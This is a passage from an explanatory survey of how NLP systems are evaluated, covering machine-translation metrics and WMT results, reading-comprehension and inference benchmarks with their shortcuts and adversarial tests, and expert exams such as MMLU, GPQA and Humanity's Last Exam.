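Showing raters the whole document may matter less than the 2018 studies suggested. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ratings of ten systems and found nearly the same ranking whether people judged documents or separate segments. Judging documents produced somewhat finer distinctions, but it did so even when the documents were incoherent, so annotators may not be using the context they are shown. Läubli's translators chose between two versions of an article, which is a different task from scoring it paragraph by paragraph.

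### Counting errors and learning from ratings

The replacement for BLEU had two parts: a more careful way for people to evaluate translations, and automatic metrics that learned from the results.

The careful method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, which Lommel and colleagues introduced in 2014. Professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. They don't choose an overall score. A formula adds up the penalties, and the version that became standard at WMT uses these weights:

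| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Text that isn't a translation at all | 25 |

The mistranslation about the minister would get 5 for the stray "not", and the paraphrase would get 0, which reverses BLEU's verdict.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) applied MQM to the best systems from WMT's 2020 contest, in English–German and Chinese–English. The official ratings had put several systems above professional translations. The MQM annotators ranked the systems very differently and put the human translations first in both language pairs. They found errors that the crowd workers had missed. So for some years researchers had been checking their metrics against poor ratings.

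MQM takes a lot of professional translators' time, so WMT now uses a quicker related method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for most languages. Annotators mark major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score less arbitrary.

Either method is too slow for daily development, which is why researchers also wanted a better automatic metric. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built the most widely used one, *COMET*. Where BLEU applies a fixed formula to words, COMET is a neural network that predicts what score a human rater would give. It works as follows:

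1. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of the RoBERTa model that solved the Winograd schemas, converts the source, the system's translation and the reference into embeddings s, h and r.
2. A program combines them into one long list of numbers: h, r, the products h ⊙ s and h ⊙ r, and the differences |h − s| and |h − r|. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two embeddings number by number.
3. A small network turns the list into a score, ŷ.
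4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce (ŷ − y)², where y is the score that people gave.

Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a translation that says "step down" can get credit when the reference says "resign". COMET-22 was trained on ratings that included those WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. Related metrics, such as CometKiwi, compare the translation only with the source and use no reference. Freitag and colleagues found that embedding-based metrics could agree with the MQM experts better than the crowd workers did.

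### Why BLEU survived

BLEU remained the standard metric for about twenty years. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Almost 99% reported BLEU and about three-quarters used nothing else, although researchers had proposed more than a hundred alternatives during the decade.

The thesis *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) gives a typical defence of automatic metrics. It concedes that they are controversial but argues that they quickly show which changes help, let groups compare systems cheaply, and remove subjectivity from judging. Developers also used BLEU to tune many systems. A procedure called minimum error rate training adjusted a system's settings to maximise its BLEU score on practice data, and a system tuned this way would look worse by any other measure.

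Convention also kept BLEU in use. Papers that reported a better metric still needed BLEU for comparison with earlier work, and reviewers expected it. But the scores were not fully comparable. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) showed that common differences in how researchers split text into words could change a score by 1.8 points, more than many of the improvements that papers reported. Post's remedy was a standard program, SacreBLEU, which probably prolonged BLEU's use by fixing one of its faults.

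There was also a good case for keeping BLEU. Its faults were well understood and its formula never changed, whereas nobody could say exactly why a neural metric scored one translation higher than another. A learned metric also needs ratings to train on, and most of the world's languages had none. The 2025 results gave this argument some support.

### Training on the metric

For its 2025 contest, WMT combined several learned metrics and model judges into an automatic ranking called AutoRank to choose which systems people would evaluate. A model judge is a general language model that receives the text, the translation and an instruction to score it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

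Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AutoRank, an automatic ranking, in all but one of the language pairs that people later evaluated. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that it ranked considerably lower in the human evaluation. From English into Japanese, for example, it fell to between 8th and 12th. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model judge and a learned metric called xCOMET, and AutoRank included versions of both.

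The worst case was Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT again led the automatic ranking but annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 78.5 for a human translation. Many systems had produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the required Egyptian dialect. Metrics can't penalise this mistake if they aren't given the name of the target language.

The training was useful. Human evaluators ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT second in Czech and Russian, and it was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs. A learned metric contains information about translation quality, so a system can improve by training on it. But after that training, a high score on the same metric is poor evidence of how much the system has improved.

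Lavie and colleagues measured the effect on the metrics. For every pair of systems, they calculated the statistical confidence that one was better, first from a metric's scores and then from human ratings, and compared the two. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a metric with no useful information gets about 0.5. They then repeated the calculation without the systems that might have trained on metrics. They also checked how well each metric ranked translations of the same passage.

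| Metric | All systems | Without metric-trained systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF (like BLEU, but with letters) | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

COMET-22 did worse than BLEU, the metric it was supposed to replace. Without the suspect systems, it caught up with BLEU, whose result hardly changed, presumably because few developers still trained their systems to maximise it. Even without a reference translation, a model judge was clearly the best at comparing systems, but it was worse than BLEU at ranking translations of a single passage. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why the old metrics had recovered, but they mention that the passages were longer and harder than before and the languages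 more varied.

BLEU depends on the quality of the reference translations. In this comparison, its agreement with people was 0.15 lower in languages where the annotators had rated the reference poorly than in those where they had ranked it first. No automatic method reliably recognised disasters, which Lavie and colleagues defined as translations that scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms. For translations into Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

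A related failure appeared in 2026, when WMT had ten language pairs without human references. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to construct substitutes. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and metrics that need no reference chose the best version of each. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, but of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Subtracting points for the wrong language solved that problem, but CometKiwi's scores for the best translations from the previous year still had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's. The metric could separate usable translations from broken ones but couldn't rank the good ones, as Mathur and colleagues had warned.

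### Harder texts and better judges

By 2024 the best systems were so close in quality that human annotators often couldn't tell them apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) examined a sample of WMT's ratings from that year and found seven of the eight systems statistically tied. A more detailed rating procedure separated all eight, but different procedures ranked them differently, so finer distinctions did not settle which system was best.

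WMT's organisers responded in 2025 by making the test harder, and subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They used a model that sees only the source text to predict how badly systems would translate each document, and kept the most difficult news stories, social media posts and speech transcripts. People then evaluated only the half of this material on which the systems' translations differed most. This succeeded in spreading out the scores. From English into Estonian, the human translation scored 83.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.8, and the weakest system evaluated by people 32.4. But these scores measure performance on texts selected for difficulty and disagreement, so somebody who wants an ordinary news story translated can't learn much from them.

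Even on this harder test, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, and in 10 of them it equalled or beat the human translation. This is much better evidence of parity than Microsoft had in 2018, since the source texts were not themselves translations and many of the annotators were professionals. Kocmi and colleagues caution that their human translations contain errors and did not get the checking that a published book or legal document would. Annotators who mark errors may also give a perfect score to a translation that is accurate but dull.

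The annotators themselves often disagreed. On passages that every annotator scored, the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where many translations were obviously unusable, but 0.23 for Chinese, where most were good. In *Hy-MT3*, a 2026 report on the newest translation models from Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a given translation typically varied by about 16 points out of 100.

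Model judges improved quickly. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's 2026 metrics contest, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash's average agreement with people was 0.830, compared with 0.746 for chrF and 0.736 for COMET-22. Gemini also led on single passages this time, though the organisers had changed how they measured agreement there. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that inexpensive open models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, also beat the older neural metrics at comparing systems.

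Language models used as judges may still favour particular systems. The Hunyuan team scored translations with its own metric, TransRubric, which averages the verdicts of two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got the highest average of more than thirty systems. When a model from OpenAI judged the same translations under a different scheme, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came fourth, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. The gaps were small and the two schemes differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the judge favoured its own work, but it is a reason to keep people involved. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare every system, without using an automatic ranking to choose which ones they would see.

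## Reading comprehension: SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

BLEU was unreliable largely because a sentence has many good translations. Researchers testing whether programs understood English could avoid this problem by asking questions with short answers that software could check. Starting in 2016, they built a series of such tests, and language models overtook the human score on one after another. Meanwhile, similar models failed in other experiments on questions that people found easy.

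### SQuAD

Before 2016, reading tests for programs were either too small to train on or semi-artificial, with words blanked out of existing text. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set out to build a large set of real questions. They sampled 536 of Wikipedia's most prominent articles, extracted 23,215 paragraphs, and paid crowd workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph. The workers had to use their own words (the web page disabled copying and pasting) and highlight the answer in the paragraph. The resulting Stanford Question Answering Dataset has 107,785 questions, including "What causes precipitation to fall?", which has the answer "gravity".

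Every answer is a run of words from the paragraph, so a system only has to choose where it starts and ends. Other workers answered the test questions again, which gave each question at least three reference answers. SQuAD has two metrics, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for words in common:

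F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the system's answer. Suppose the system answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives no credit. Both of the system's words are in the reference, so P = 1. The reference has four words, not counting "the", so R = 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. If there are several references, the system gets the highest of its scores against them.

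To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each question as the human answer and scored it against the other workers' answers. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their errors were harmless differences in how many words they included. On SQuAD 1.1, the revised version that most researchers used, the scores were 82.3% and 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%, so the human score a machine had to beat could differ by about ten points depending on the method.

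When SQuAD was released, a simple statistical model scored 51.0% on F1. The best published model reached 77.8% by November 2016 and 84.7% by July 2017. By June 2018, some systems had passed the human score on exact match. Exact match was the easier human score to beat because it depends on choosing the same first and last words as the annotators, whose habits a system could learn from more than 87,000 training examples.

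### Distractor sentences and SQuAD 2.0

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether SQuAD models could tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. They left the question and answer alone and added a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the method works like this:

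1. A program swaps key words for opposites or near neighbours: "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the right grammatical type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer. The program tries the surviving versions, of which there are at most five, and keeps the one that hurts the model most.

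Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 97% of their new errors. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of that drop came from counting only the worst result across several versions of each question, so a single careless mistake lowered the score. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2%, while the models still lost about 20 to 34 points.

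They then trained one of the models on paragraphs with distractors, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they moved the distractor to the beginning of the paragraph and used a new list of fake answers, the model scored only 39.2%. It had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the fake answers on the old list.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) attributed part of the problem to every SQuAD question having an answer in its paragraph. A model could pick the phrase that looked most related to the question without checking whether it was an answer. The paper therefore added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowd workers wrote them to resemble the old questions and made sure that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming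 it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A new question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the system should decline to answer instead of giving the name of the 1940 act.

About half of the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, so a program that always declines to answer scores 48.9% on F1. The best model in the SQuAD 2.0 paper scored 66.3%, compared with 85.8% for the same design on SQuAD 1.1. The human score, now based on a majority vote of about five people per question, was 89.5%. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that systems built on BERT, the Google language model on which RoBERTa is based, had already come extremely close to the human score by May 2019.

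### Shortcuts in natural language inference

The evidence of shortcuts was even clearer in another popular task, natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. MultiNLI later used the same procedure with more varied texts.

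In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label. They also scored three strong models, which were given both sentences, separately on the "easy" items that the classifier had got right and the "hard" ones it had got wrong. The table shows the results for the best of the three.

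| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best full model | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI (same genres as training) | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise quickly, they wrote "nobody" or said that someone was sleeping. To write something neutral, they added a reason or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. They may have learned some of these habits from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for a premise about two dogs in a field. Both "animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be clues to entailment.

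The models were still well above chance on the hard items, so they had learned more than these clues. Some items may be easy for legitimate reasons, since a sentence about a dog can entail one about an animal. Deleting the easy items wouldn't fix the dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make "no" a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction.

Classifiers of this kind show that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models directly. They guessed three rules that a model might have learned from MultiNLI, and generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which the rules get right and half of which they get wrong. They called the test HANS. All three rules tell the model to answer "entailment":

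| Rule: assume entailment if the hypothesis... | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

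BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI itself. On HANS, guessing would give 50%, three linguists averaged 97%, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment or not, so they weren't following the same rules as BERT.

MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 examples that supported the first rule and only 261 that contradicted it, so a model lost little accuracy by following it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of this gain came from memorising templates. When they left sentences like "The authors were supported by the tourists" out of the added data, BERT got every one of them wrong. BERT's MultiNLI score only moved from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the standard test barely distinguished a model that had unlearned the rules from one that still followed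 them.

### GLUE

By 2018 many researchers were working on general-purpose language models and wanted to test them on more than one task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). They chose datasets that researchers already considered interesting and difficult, with training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples. They expected models that could apply what they had learned elsewhere to do better on the small datasets. Developers uploaded their systems' answers to a website, which scored them and published a leaderboard.

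The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, the GLUE website averages those first. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 70.0, and they judged that the methods of the time could not solve GLUE. OpenAI's GPT soon reached 72.8 and BERT 80.2.

GLUE had no overall human baseline until Nangia and Bowman measured one in 2019. They gave crowd workers short instructions and twenty practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. People scored 87.1. The best model as of 24 May 2019, a variant of BERT, scored 83.9.

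| Task | People | Best model, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Is the film review positive? | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| Are two Quora questions duplicates? | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| Inference: MultiNLI | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| Inference: does a sentence answer a SQuAD question? | 91.2 | 95.8 |
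| Inference: older contests | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| Inference: Winograd schemas | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | **87.1** | **83.9** |

People's 3.2-point lead in the average score came entirely from the Winograd schemas. That task had fewer than 150 test items, and the model did no better on it than it would have by always giving the more common answer. On the other eight tasks, the model was already slightly ahead on average. The average also combines different units, since the grammar score is a correlation multiplied by 100 and most of the others are percentages of right answers.

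The human figures are also low because the workers saw few examples of how the data was labelled, a disadvantage that has little to do with understanding. On the Quora questions, Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's own labels. The workers had to infer what the labellers meant by "duplicate" from twenty examples, while the model had 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman gave BERT at most 500 examples per task, its average fell to 68.5.

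A new training method then raised machine scores on the Winograd task to 90.4%, which alone added 2.8 points to the average. By early July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, the top score was 88.4, above the human score of 87.1. GLUE also included a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs, which experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation. GLUE's designers had checked this part of the benchmark for hypothesis-only clues. The best models still scored only 0.42 on it, compared with 0.80 for people, on a scale where guessing gets 0.

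### SuperGLUE

Wang and Bowman's team had already prepared a successor to GLUE. For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked researchers in the field to propose tasks and received about thirty proposals. They required tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and that had existing public training data and a trustworthy automatic metric. The metric requirement ruled out some text-generation tasks scored with metrics like BLEU. They then tested BERT and human workers on the remaining tasks and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people.

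SuperGLUE kept eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE, which were the older inference contests and a new version of the Winograd schemas. The others included yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, questions about causes and effects, and questions about whether a word means the same thing in two phrases, such as "board" in "room and board" and "nailed boards across the windows". The overall score was again a plain average of the task scores. People scored 89.8 and the best BERT baseline 71.5, a gap of 18 points that Wang and colleagues expected to be hard to close.

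Microsoft's DeBERTa closed it in January 2021 with a score of 90.3. SuperGLUE had lasted about twenty months.

The human baseline was so rough that a lead of half a point meant very little. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes how the baseline was made. Four of the eight human scores came from earlier papers by other teams. For the rest, the SuperGLUE team excluded workers who did worse than the median in training, then gave five workers 100 test items per task and took the majority vote. This produced human scores of 100% on two tasks, but a majority vote that is right 97% of the time would still get all 100 items right about one time in twenty.

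GLUE and SuperGLUE each averaged scores over eight or nine tasks, and their designers called both benchmarks evaluations of "general-purpose language understanding". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects that this framing turned success on a few particular tasks into a general marker of progress for the field. Nobody had shown that the tasks represented language understanding. They were tasks for which data already existed, and SuperGLUE's were also tasks on which BERT did badly in 2019.

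### Dynabench

One response to fixed tests saturating within a year or two was to keep changing the test. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people write questions for a current model and see immediately whether the model gets them wrong. Other people check that each question is fair and its intended answer correct. The questions become test and training data, developers use them to train a stronger model, and the next round targets that model.

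The best evidence for this approach came from the Adversarial NLI dataset, which supplied the first three rounds of Dynabench's inference task. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds, where guessing would give roughly 33%. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020, scored barely above chance when given only a few examples.

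These figures overstate how bad the models were. In the later rounds, crowd workers trying to fool the model succeeded in less than one in ten attempts. The test consisted of those successful attempts, so low scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected. The share of attempts that succeed is arguably a better measure, and Kiela and colleagues proposed using it, although it depends on who writes the questions. They wanted to recruit linguists because ordinary workers were finding it harder to fool the models.

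Selecting questions this way ties the test to the target model. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. If people collect only questions that fool A, A will score zero and B may score 90%. This breaks the first condition for a sound estimate of a model's error, that the test data be independent of the model. WinoGrande, whose designers used RoBERTa to filter out easy problems, had the same defect. Kiela and colleagues knew of the danger, and for the fourth round they used two models of different designs as joint targets. This made the test less dependent on either model, but it still depended on what that year's models could not do.

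A related project, Beat the AI, also found that writers targeting a stronger model needed more time for each valid question, and that other people did worse on the resulting questions. Some of the added difficulty therefore affected humans as well as models.

Kiela and colleagues' main defence was that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance, particularly for systems that people use in critical settings. In a 2023 post for Contextual AI, an AI company, Kiela and three co-authors wrote that Dynabench's adversarial datasets were still far from solved. By then Meta had handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

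### Bowman and Dahl's conditions

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that evaluation was broken, since unreliable and biased systems scored so highly that a better one had little room to outscore them. Bowman had worked on SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and had co-authored Gururangan's study of their flaws. Bowman and Dahl called for improvements in four areas, and the benchmarks above show why each was needed.

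The first condition is that a system can't do well on the dataset without the ability in question. SNLI failed this condition, since a classifier scored 67% without reading the premise. The second is reliable annotation. Careful people could not reproduce the labels on the Quora task, so it partly tested whether a system could guess the labellers' policy.

The third problem is that some test sets are small. One SuperGLUE task has 250 test items. At 95% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two systems that score one point apart. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the differences between their scores shrink.

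The last condition concerns social bias, which can raise a model's accuracy score if the data reflect it. SuperGLUE tested for this separately with pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun, and measured the share of pairs for which the model gave the same answer to both. BERT scored close to perfect, but only because it was answering almost at random, and a program that always gave one answer would have scored 100%.

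Bowman and Dahl argued that adversarial collection addressed none of these causes. It guarantees that current models will do badly, but in their view it "only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". For example, if the target model handles negation well, few questions about negation will fool it, so few will enter the test. A later model that handles negation badly would then lose almost no points.

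This is a strong argument against ranking models by their scores on adversarial data, but a weaker one against using such data to find faults. Jia and Liang used it to find faults, as did McCoy and colleagues. Both groups started from a specific hypothesis about what models were doing wrong and checked that people didn't make the same mistakes. Dynabench tried to use one dataset both to rank models and to find their faults.

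### Testing without task training

Meanwhile, researchers were changing how they used these benchmarks. For a typical GLUE or SuperGLUE entry, developers took a general language model and fine-tuned it, training it further on examples from each task. BERT's SuperGLUE baseline used a separately trained copy of the model for every task. GPT-3 could attempt a task from written instructions and a handful of examples in its input, with no further training. Contextual AI's post credits GPT-3 with moving the field towards "zero-shot" and "few-shot" testing, in which one unchanged model attempts every task after seeing no examples or only a few.

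Testing models without fine-tuning removed an important source of shortcuts. The same kind of worker, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and test questions in SNLI, so fine-tuning taught a model the workers' habits along with the task. A model that has never seen the training set has much less opportunity to learn to associate the word "nobody" with contradiction. The comparison with people also became fairer, since Nangia and Bowman's workers had seen only twenty examples.

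Models like GPT-3 learn from an enormous amount of web text, which may include test questions and their answers. This contamination became harder to rule out just as it became possible to test models on material that came without a training set, including exams written for people, which MMLU used.

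## Expert exams: from MMLU to unsolved problems

Because GPT-3 could attempt tasks without further training, benchmark designers could now test any subject for which somebody had written questions.

### MMLU and BIG-bench

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known of these exams. The researchers took the rapid progress on SuperGLUE as a sign that benchmarks like it missed important parts of language understanding. Models had also been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but existing benchmarks tested little of the specialised knowledge in those texts.

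MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice because free-form answers had no standard metric. The prompt contains up to five solved examples from the subject, then the test question and the word "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability.

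Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better. The largest scored 43.9%, while UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. Crowd workers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where it was published and an educated guess where it wasn't.

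GPT-3's results were very uneven, with 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

BIG-bench (2022) relied on volunteers to contribute a wide range of tasks. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), it had more than 200, and anybody could submit another if they explained why the ability it tested mattered. The organisers hoped that a growing collection would outlast benchmarks that people dropped once models reached human level. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did poorly on it compared with human experts. But because the set of tasks changes as it grows, average scores from different years aren't comparable.

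### Wrong answers and leaked questions

MMLU contains errors, so even someone who knew every subject perfectly would not score 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors, and a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. In some college chemistry questions, the extraction software had turned the end of the question into option A, so the original option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is not included.

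When Gema and colleagues counted only the virology questions without errors, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and from 16th place to joint first. The higher score is convincing evidence that the errors mattered, but the change in rank is much weaker evidence because only 43 questions were left and one question separated first place from fifth.

In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the answers, since good reasoning shouldn't lead to a wrong answer. That is possible, but some of the faulty questions were only unclear, and a model could still guess the intended answer.

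*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly for contamination with GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hired people to write similar problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k examples and had to produce a problem with a given number of steps. After several rounds of checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems remained and became GSM1k. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that does worse on the new one was probably trained on the old one.

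Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the difficulty of the old and new problems in three ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have the largest drops. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Contamination had inflated some scores, but most of the ability was real. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

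### GPQA

Much of MMLU was on the open web, where a search engine could find it. GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, consists of 448 new four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how its designers, Rein and colleagues, built it:

1. Experts in a field wrote the questions.
2. Other experts, who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one, tried to answer them.
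3. Skilled people from other fields also tried, with unrestricted web access. They spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average.

The experts scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for errors they recognised in retrospect. The non-experts scored 34% and GPT-4 39%. The procedure improved on MMLU's because it also tested the questions. The experts' scores were evidence that the answers were correct, and the gap between experts and non-experts showed that the questions required expertise.

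Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which both experts agreed with the reference answer and most non-experts were wrong. This selection makes the answers more trustworthy but makes it harder to compare models with experts. People often compare a model's Diamond score with the experts' 65%, which comes from the full set. The same experts' score on Diamond wouldn't be a fair baseline either, because the designers chose its questions partly by how those experts had answered them.

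GPQA lasted longer than most benchmarks, but by 2026 it was saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 96.3%. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. In its *GPQA Diamond*, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place are one or two questions apart.

### Humanity's Last Exam

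The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released a harder exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that models had scored above 90% on MMLU, and presents the new benchmark as the last broad academic exam with definite answers that anyone would need. The exam has 2,500 questions, some with images. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

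Contributors first had to try each question on leading models, and the organisers accepted only questions that the models failed. This filter makes the exam difficult, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and 30 of them have a wrong reference answer. If the models can solve 70% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 291 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 9%. If the models can solve 90% of the sound questions, it rises to about 24%.

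FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers checked similar questions themselves and put the rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Human review might have caught these mistakes, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to the same article. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

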